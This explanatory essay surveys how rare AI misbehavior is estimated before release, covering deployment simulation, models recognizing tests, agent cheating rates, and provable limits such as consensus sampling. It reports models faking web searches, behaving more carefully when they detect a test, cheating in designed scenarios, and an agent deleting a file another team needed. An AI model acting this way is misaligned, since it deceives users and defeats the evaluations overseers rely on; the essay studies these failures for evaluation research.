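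Across three model releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some of the behaviors are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that preserves these differences will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates.

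Williams and colleagues had preregistered a stricter test, recording the method and the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The test scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the actual counts. The simulation's forecasts scored better than the assumption of unchanged rates for 11 of 20 behaviors, but not on average (p = 0.66). They scored better than the forecasts from the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the team corrected an error in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat this result as confirmatory. The forecasts were also not finished before GPT-5.4 was released. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, and replaced it on April 20, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had inspected the outcomes.

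The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model pretends to have searched the web. The simulation predicted one case in about 59,000 replies, but the actual rate was one in about 2,800. Assuming that the rate would stay the same would have given a much better forecast.

To find the source of such errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. Because the users' requests were the same, any difference between the new replies and the real ones must come from the simulation. Most of the large errors came from this source, probably because the simulation did not run the model through the same software as the product. Without this problem, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The team says it has since fixed the software mismatch. Tests therefore need both a representative sample of requests and a model that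 runs as it does in the product.

Rates also change while a model is in use. For the typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during this time. Williams and colleagues conclude that using only very recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts than using conversations from longer periods, as they did.

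OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. It advises against relying on the method for behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### A claim that no new misbehavior would appear

Williams and colleagues also preregistered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003% or more between 7 and 21 days after GPT-5.4's release. This is a good example for other claims because it specifies the product, the period and the threshold, and the plan set out how to decide whether a behavior is new.

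The threshold comes from a calculation in the study's appendix, which makes two assumptions. One is that the audit will find any new behavior that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The other is that there are at most ten new behaviors. To keep the total chance of missing one at 5%, the team allows each a chance of 0.5%. They then look for the lowest rate θ at which a sample of about 700,000 conversations would include fewer than ten cases with at most this probability:

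Pr[Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05/10, so θ ≈ 2.86 × 10⁻⁵.

At this rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average. The threshold is almost seven times the limit that the rule of three would give if a perfect grader looked for a single behavior, named in advance, and never found it. If the model writes a billion replies a day, a new behavior with a rate just below the threshold would occur about 28,000 times a day.

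The audit found no new kind of misbehavior in the real conversations, which is consistent with the claim. If it had found one with ten or more cases, the team would not have concluded that the claim was true. But ten cases in 700,000 is only half the threshold rate, so they would not have refuted it either. With a binomial test at the 5% level, corrected for ten possible behaviors, refuting the claim would have taken about 33 cases of one behavior. Any number from 10 to 32 would have left the question open. A developer who makes such a claim should state in advance how many cases would stop them from concluding that it is true and how many would refute it.

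The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the audit catches every behavior that occurs more than ten times. The main evidence for it is a single detection, of calculator hacking in an earlier model. If the audit overlooks a subtler behavior that occurs 50 times, the claim is false, but nothing in the result shows it.

The method cannot reliably find much rarer failures, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. A simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, as importance sampling does. But this approach would still miss a failure that arises only when people use a new tool, if the old conversations contain no occasion to use it.

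### Models that recognize a test

Even if the test requests match those the model receives in use, the measured failure rate will be wrong if the model recognizes that it is being tested (called evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result. The statistics of clean tests assume that the model fails on a given request as often in testing as in use. That assumption is false if the model is more careful during tests, no matter how many tests it passes.

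Williams and colleagues tested how easily GPT-5.2 can recognize tests by giving a separate copy of the model complete records of its work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified at least 98.9% of the records in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

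A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of the records from two groups of alignment tests, but in 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about oversight more generally, which researchers call metagaming, appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

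Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 98.9% of tests. Then only the remaining 1.1% provide any evidence about its behavior in use. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate in situations it doesn't recognize as tests is about 0.27%, rather than the 0.003% it would be if every test counted.

The essay *Deployment Awareness* argues that evaluation awareness is less dangerous than it seems. If a model recognizes most tests but often misbehaves when it doesn't detect one, the few tests it misses can expose it. A model that misbehaves in 10% of unrecognized situations would do so about 110 times in 100,000 tests. These missed tests help much less with rare failures, and not at all if the model misbehaves only when it is certain it is not being tested.

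Replayed conversations look much more like real use. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. These averages could still hide a difference between the two in the rare conversations where a serious failure is possible, and a model might be especially likely to suspect that those are tests.

Evaluation awareness appears to grow as training continues. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a large training run in which it rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The news outlet Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor did. Apollo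 Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this made its tests less useful.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to test realistically because their behavior depends on files, websites and other services as well as on the user's request. A single coding session can involve hundreds of commands. Recreating these conditions is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

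Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses instead. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a third model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them. At 50%, that model would be unable to tell the two apart, though a better judge might.

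### What outside auditors can check

An auditor testing a privacy guarantee needs the training code and can use any dataset, so they don't need the developer's private data. But an outside auditor checking a model's failure rate needs a sample of real use, which usually only the developer has.

Williams and colleagues tested whether public conversations could replace private ones. They repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

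Such averages hide large differences between behaviors. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the errors for six behaviors related to work by agents, including lying about tools and inventing facts, were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little work by agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two messages from the user, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

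Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full written reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviors rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for one behavior, hiding uncertainty, roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll could measure these errors only because they work at OpenAI and could compare the forecasts with private data. An outsider who applies the method to another company's model can't tell whether the result is off by a factor of 2 or 40. Sheahan and Carroll therefore recommend that companies check newer public datasets against their private data, especially datasets with long conversations and tool use.

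### Rates from designed scenarios

Many published failure rates come from scenarios that testers designed, not from samples of real use. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. These figures are averages over 25 scenarios written by Gray Swan's researchers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

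The average gives every scenario the same weight, however often it occurs in practice. An agent that cheated in one run in five of a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would also score 0.8%. Its expected rate of cheating would be 20% for a customer whose work always resembles that scenario and zero for one whose work never does. The averages are also imprecise because there are few scenarios and repetitions. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%.

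The cheating rate depends on the instructions, even when the tasks are the same. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises with three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the ordinary instructions and 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models, however, cheated more when told not to. NIST, which reviewed records of earlier tests for cheating, describes its figures as what its current tool detected, not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

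Designed scenarios may still be useful for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by how often a grader found any fault in their replies to WildChat conversations. For 11 of these models, they compared the ranking with one from Petri, which uses artificial scenarios meant to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also affects serious failures. But Sheahan and Carroll caution that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as agreeing to too much or making things up.

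## Could any guarantee about model behavior play the part of the privacy proof?

A privacy auditor can catch an error because a proof sets a limit that the measured privacy loss must not exceed. Nobody has proved a comparable limit on how often a general-purpose language model behaves unsafely. But some systems have a proven limit on the probability of particular outputs that holds for every prompt, even one written to defeat the model's safeguards. These systems compare the probability of each answer under one model with its probability under one or more others.

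### Holding a large model to a small one

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a company that wants its chatbot to discuss only one subject, such as medicine. Their method, VALID, has a capable general model write the answers. A much smaller guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject, then rates how probable each answer is. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the large model gives answer y to prompt x, and G(y) the probability that the guide produces the same text without seeing the prompt. The system returns the answer only if

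p(y|x) ≤ 2^(bN) · G(y),

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and b is an allowance in bits per token. Otherwise it tries again, and after T failed attempts it declines to answer.

In a single attempt, the system returns y with probability p(y|x) if y passes this check, and never if it doesn't. Either way, the probability is at most 2^(bN) · G(y). Over T attempts it is therefore at most

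T · 2^(bN) · G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear in this expression, so no jailbreak can raise the limit.

For example, let b be 5, which allows a factor of 32 per token, and let T be 1. If the guide gives each token of a 20-token medical answer a probability of 0.1, the limit is (32 × 0.1)^20, which is far above 1 and so rules out nothing. If it gives each token of a 20-token answer about tax fraud a probability of 0.001, the limit is (32 × 0.001)^20, or about 10⁻³⁰.

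Emde and colleagues tested a medical system that combined Llama-3-8B with a guide model of 184 million parameters. They used answers to general-knowledge questions as the forbidden responses. To limit the probability of each forbidden response to 10⁻⁵, the system had to reject 15% of acceptable medical answers. Scores on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% for the unrestricted model to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, because the system rejected more correct answers.

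The proof covers every prompt, but the test covers only a sample of forbidden responses, because nobody can list them all. The limit also applies to each response separately. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year could choose a limit of about 10⁻⁹. That is low enough for a single forbidden response, but a million of them, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, could together appear once in 1,000 requests.

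One could instead limit the total probability of a forbidden response to 2^(bN) times the guide's overall probability of producing one. For 20-token answers with b = 5, that multiplier is about 10³⁰, so the limit is below 1 only if the guide produces forbidden text less than once in 10³⁰ attempts, a rate too low to confirm by sampling.

The guide also scores an answer without taking the question into account. "Once a year" is a good answer to how often to file taxes and a bad one to how often to shower, but a guide trained on tax advice gives it the same score in both cases. Emde and colleagues say that the guide probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings either. So although the method can keep a model on its subject, it can't make its answers on that subject safe.

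### Comparing a model with one that never saw the work

VALID builds on a guarantee designed for copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call a model near access-free if, for every copyrighted work in its training data, its outputs stay close to those of a "safe" model trained without that work. For every prompt x and every event E, such as producing something substantially similar to the work,

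p(E|x) ≤ 2^b · safe(E|x).

A model that never saw a long text is extremely unlikely to reproduce it, so the limit can be tiny even if b is fairly large.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in half and train one model on each half. If each work appears in only one half, one of the two models was not trained on it. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose each half-model reproduces a different memorized work half the time, and the two models otherwise behave identically. Each work has a probability of zero under the other model, so the combined model never reproduces either one. The remaining outputs become twice as likely, so b = 1. In general, the factor 2^b is one divided by the sum of the lower probabilities before rescaling.

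In language models with 350 million parameters, combining the half-models token by token slightly improved their predictions. The average b per token was about 7% of the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. Roughly speaking, if the safe model would produce a passage with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the combined model would produce it with probability at most about 10⁻⁹³.

For images, Vyas and colleagues used a version that samples from a model trained on all the data and rejects outputs that are much less likely under either half-model. The training data were CIFAR-10 plus many copies of two photographs, which stood in for copyrighted works. The filter rejected 3.5% of the images, and neither photograph appeared in 2,000 samples from the filtered model. By the rule of three, that result alone limits the rate of copying to 0.15%. The proven factor was about 2⁵⁰¹, but they estimate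 that a safe model would produce an exact copy with a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. Multiplying the two gives a limit below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, though it covers only exact copies.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that near access-free models can still copy their training data word for word. In one construction, a half-model stores its training texts in a lookup table and returns the matching text whenever a prompt describes that text's ideas. The other half-model never saw the text and gives it a probability of, say, 10⁻⁵⁰. The lower of the two probabilities is 10⁻⁵⁰ for this text and zero for every other, so after rescaling the text has probability 1. The theorem still holds, but b is about 166 bits on this prompt, which makes the limit useless.

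Cohen also showed that the guarantee weakens over many prompts. Even if b is small and fixed, every answer can leak a little of the training data, and a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct all of it. Differential privacy doesn't have this problem because it protects the finished model, so asking more questions doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### Requiring several models to agree

In the lookup-table example, the combined model could have declined to answer when its two halves disagreed. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) adds this option and extends the method to groups of models, some of which may be malicious. The algorithm requires the number of safe models as an input, but not their identities.

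Suppose an operator has three models and assumes that two are safe. On some prompt, the safe models each give a harmful answer with a probability of one in a billion, while the third, which an attacker has altered, gives it half the time. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and samples an answer, so the harmful one comes up about one time in six. The algorithm then accepts the answer with a probability equal to

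(average of the two lowest probabilities) / (average of all three),

which here is about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The chance of returning the harmful answer in that round is one-sixth of this, or one in a billion, the same as for a safe model. If the algorithm rejects the answer, it starts another round, and after R rounds it abstains. With s safe models, therefore,

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

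This holds for every prompt and every definition of a harmful output, so nobody has to define harm to run the algorithm.

This guarantee requires the system to abstain sometimes, and how often depends on how much the safe models overlap. If the two safe models in the example overlap by 20% and the third never agrees with them, each round has a 10% chance of producing an answer. To answer 95% of the time, the system needs 29 rounds, which raises the limit from one in a billion to 29 in a billion. With an overlap of one in a million, answering even half the time would take about 1.4 million rounds and make the limit about 1.4 million times higher. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer.

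A test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 trials, however, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe pictures extends to 12%. The two safe sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely.

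The guarantee applies to one answer at a time. With four rounds, each answer can leak at most 2.3 bits of a secret, so about 29 answers could leak the 67 bits of a card number. The guarantee also fails if too few models are safe on a given prompt. An attacker who relies on a planted trigger has to put the same one in several models, but some jailbreaks already work on many models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that uses the record of rejected answers to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task.

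An auditor could test consensus sampling by putting a model that always fails into the group and counting how often the failure gets through, much as a privacy auditor tests DP-SGD. Kalai and colleagues ran a similar experiment with strings of 64 random bits. The unsafe source encoded a secret in every string, while the safe sources matched an eight-bit secret by chance about once in 256 strings. The results of 20,000 trials at each setting followed the theory. As in a privacy audit, a rate clearly above the limit would have revealed a mistake. But this kind of test checks only the factor R, not how often the safe models themselves fail.

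### What differential privacy implies for behavior

Differential privacy also limits behavior relative to another model, in this case one trained without certain examples. The definition covers anything a finished model does as well as the model itself. Let E be the event that training produces a model which then gives an unsafe answer to a certain prompt, and let β be the probability of E when k particular examples are missing from the training data. Adding one example can multiply the probability by at most e^ε and then add δ. After k additions,

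Pr[E] ≤ e^(kε) · β + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) · δ.

The sum in brackets is at most k · e^((k−1)ε). For ε = 1 and k = 3, this gives a limit of about 20β + 22δ. The table shows the result for a base rate β of one in a billion.

| δ | Part due to the base rate | Part due to δ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ | about 2 in 100 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | about 2 in 10,000 |

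With δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit would be about 2 in 10,000 even if the base rate were zero. (Adding the terms exactly gives 11δ instead of 22δ, or about 1 in 10,000.) A δ small enough for privacy can therefore be far too large for a claim about rare behavior.

The probability in this calculation also averages over the randomness of training. A limit of 2 in 100 million allows one training run in 50 million to produce a model that always fails on the prompt. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a particular trained model's failure rate is more than 20 times the limit is at most 5%.

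This guarantee is useful against someone who slips a few malicious examples into the training data, but it barely limits behavior learned from many examples. At ε = 1, 21 examples are enough to raise the limit from one in a billion to above 100%. At VaultGemma's ε of 2, 11 are enough. A model trained under a valid privacy guarantee can therefore still learn to flatter users from thousands of conversations.

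The guarantee also doesn't provide the base rate, and confirming a rate of one in a billion by testing would take three billion tests with no unsafe behavior.

Cohen applies the same reasoning to copyright. If a training set gives access to 200,000 copyrighted works, none of which appears in more than one training example, and ε is 5, the probability of copying any of them is at most about 30 million times the base rate, plus 200,000 times δ. The base rate is the chance that a careful user would produce something too similar to a work the model had never seen. Cohen guesses that such a user could keep this chance between one in a million and one in a billion. Even at one in a billion, with δ at zero, the limit is 3%. Cohen considers the result mostly theoretical for datasets of this size and more practical for tens of thousands of examples.

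### Estimating failures from a model's weights

A base rate might instead come from analyzing the network itself. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is trying to use a network's weights to estimate how often it fails, without running it on sample inputs. Such an estimate could in principle reveal a trigger that never appears in testing.

The center has achieved this for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study simple layered networks whose inputs follow a bell curve. Their method starts with the known input distribution and calculates how each layer changes the signals' average, variances and correlations, and further statistics called cumulants, which describe how far the signals depart from a bell curve. It keeps only the most important of these statistics, so the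 result is approximate.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was sometimes over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage was even greater for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much computation as running the network on N samples. For example, with the computation needed for 10,000 samples, it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in a million, where sampling would almost always find nothing.

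Wu and colleagues also proved that, for wide enough networks of a fixed depth, the method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The theorem assumes a simpler kind of unit than the experiments used. It also concerns the average error over all random choices of weights, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network, whereas a privacy proof holds for every dataset.

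Training makes the problem much harder because it gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't track. Wu and Hilton worked with small trained language models in 2024, before the center turned to random networks. The center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, includes one with 432 parameters, and just matching the accuracy of random sampling on it would be "a major research breakthrough". *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which introduces the center's contest to improve the estimates, reports that they break down as the number of layers grows, even for random networks.

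The center hopes to follow the structure as it forms during training and use it to correct the estimates. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains why this might be necessary. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network were scrambled this way, analyzing its finished weights would be hopeless, but someone who had watched its training might still understand it. According to the essay, the method also needs a description of real users' requests, which must come from samples. The essay argues that sampling is acceptable here because users' requests, unlike a model that training may have shaped to look safe, have not been shaped for that purpose.

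Formal verification aims for certainty instead of an estimate by proving that a system meets a specification. It has made significant progress on simpler networks, and some methods can certify that a language model withstands small changes to a given input. But *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* explains that existing techniques don't readily extend to bounding the probability of a harmful answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. The tree search over possible answers proves only lower bounds on that probability, so as of 2026 upper limits still come from sampling.

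### Whether harm can be specified

Some critics doubt that a better proof technique would solve the problem, because a proof needs an exact statement of what must not happen. This debate has already arisen over copyright. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran, whose argument Cohen discusses, object that guarantees of this kind are too strict, because they restrict a model's use of ideas and facts, which copyright leaves free, and also too lenient, because they miss a protected passage that appears in many training texts. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann add that near access-freeness doesn't match the law, since someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

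Cohen agrees that copyright can't be reduced to a formula, but argues that a proof can still be useful if it limits a particular risk under stated conditions, as proofs about encryption do. The theorem holds however a court defines "substantially similar." Consensus sampling likewise works for any set of harmful outputs.

This answers only part of the objection. We can guarantee that a system is at most 29 times as risky as its safest members without defining harm, but converting that guarantee into a failure rate requires a definition, because someone has to measure how often those members cause harm. The accuracy of that measurement depends on the grader, even if the proof is sound.

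Some harms also don't come from any single output. Kalai and colleagues give the examples of harm to society, such as unequal treatment of different groups, and harm that arises over several interactions. An agent could also cause damage through a series of individually harmless commands. In principle, one could treat the whole series as a single output, but independently trained models would rarely agree on anything that long, so the system would nearly always abstain. The center has a more ambitious plan, which is to train models against an estimate of catastrophic behavior, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the question of what to align models to the most neglected part of that plan.

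Supporters of these guarantees expect the most progress where acceptable answers are few or closely specified. Kalai and colleagues note that models overlap much more on yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and factual identifications than on long free-form text. They also suggest training models to overlap more. They add that the strict early method for copyright led to more practical versions within two years.
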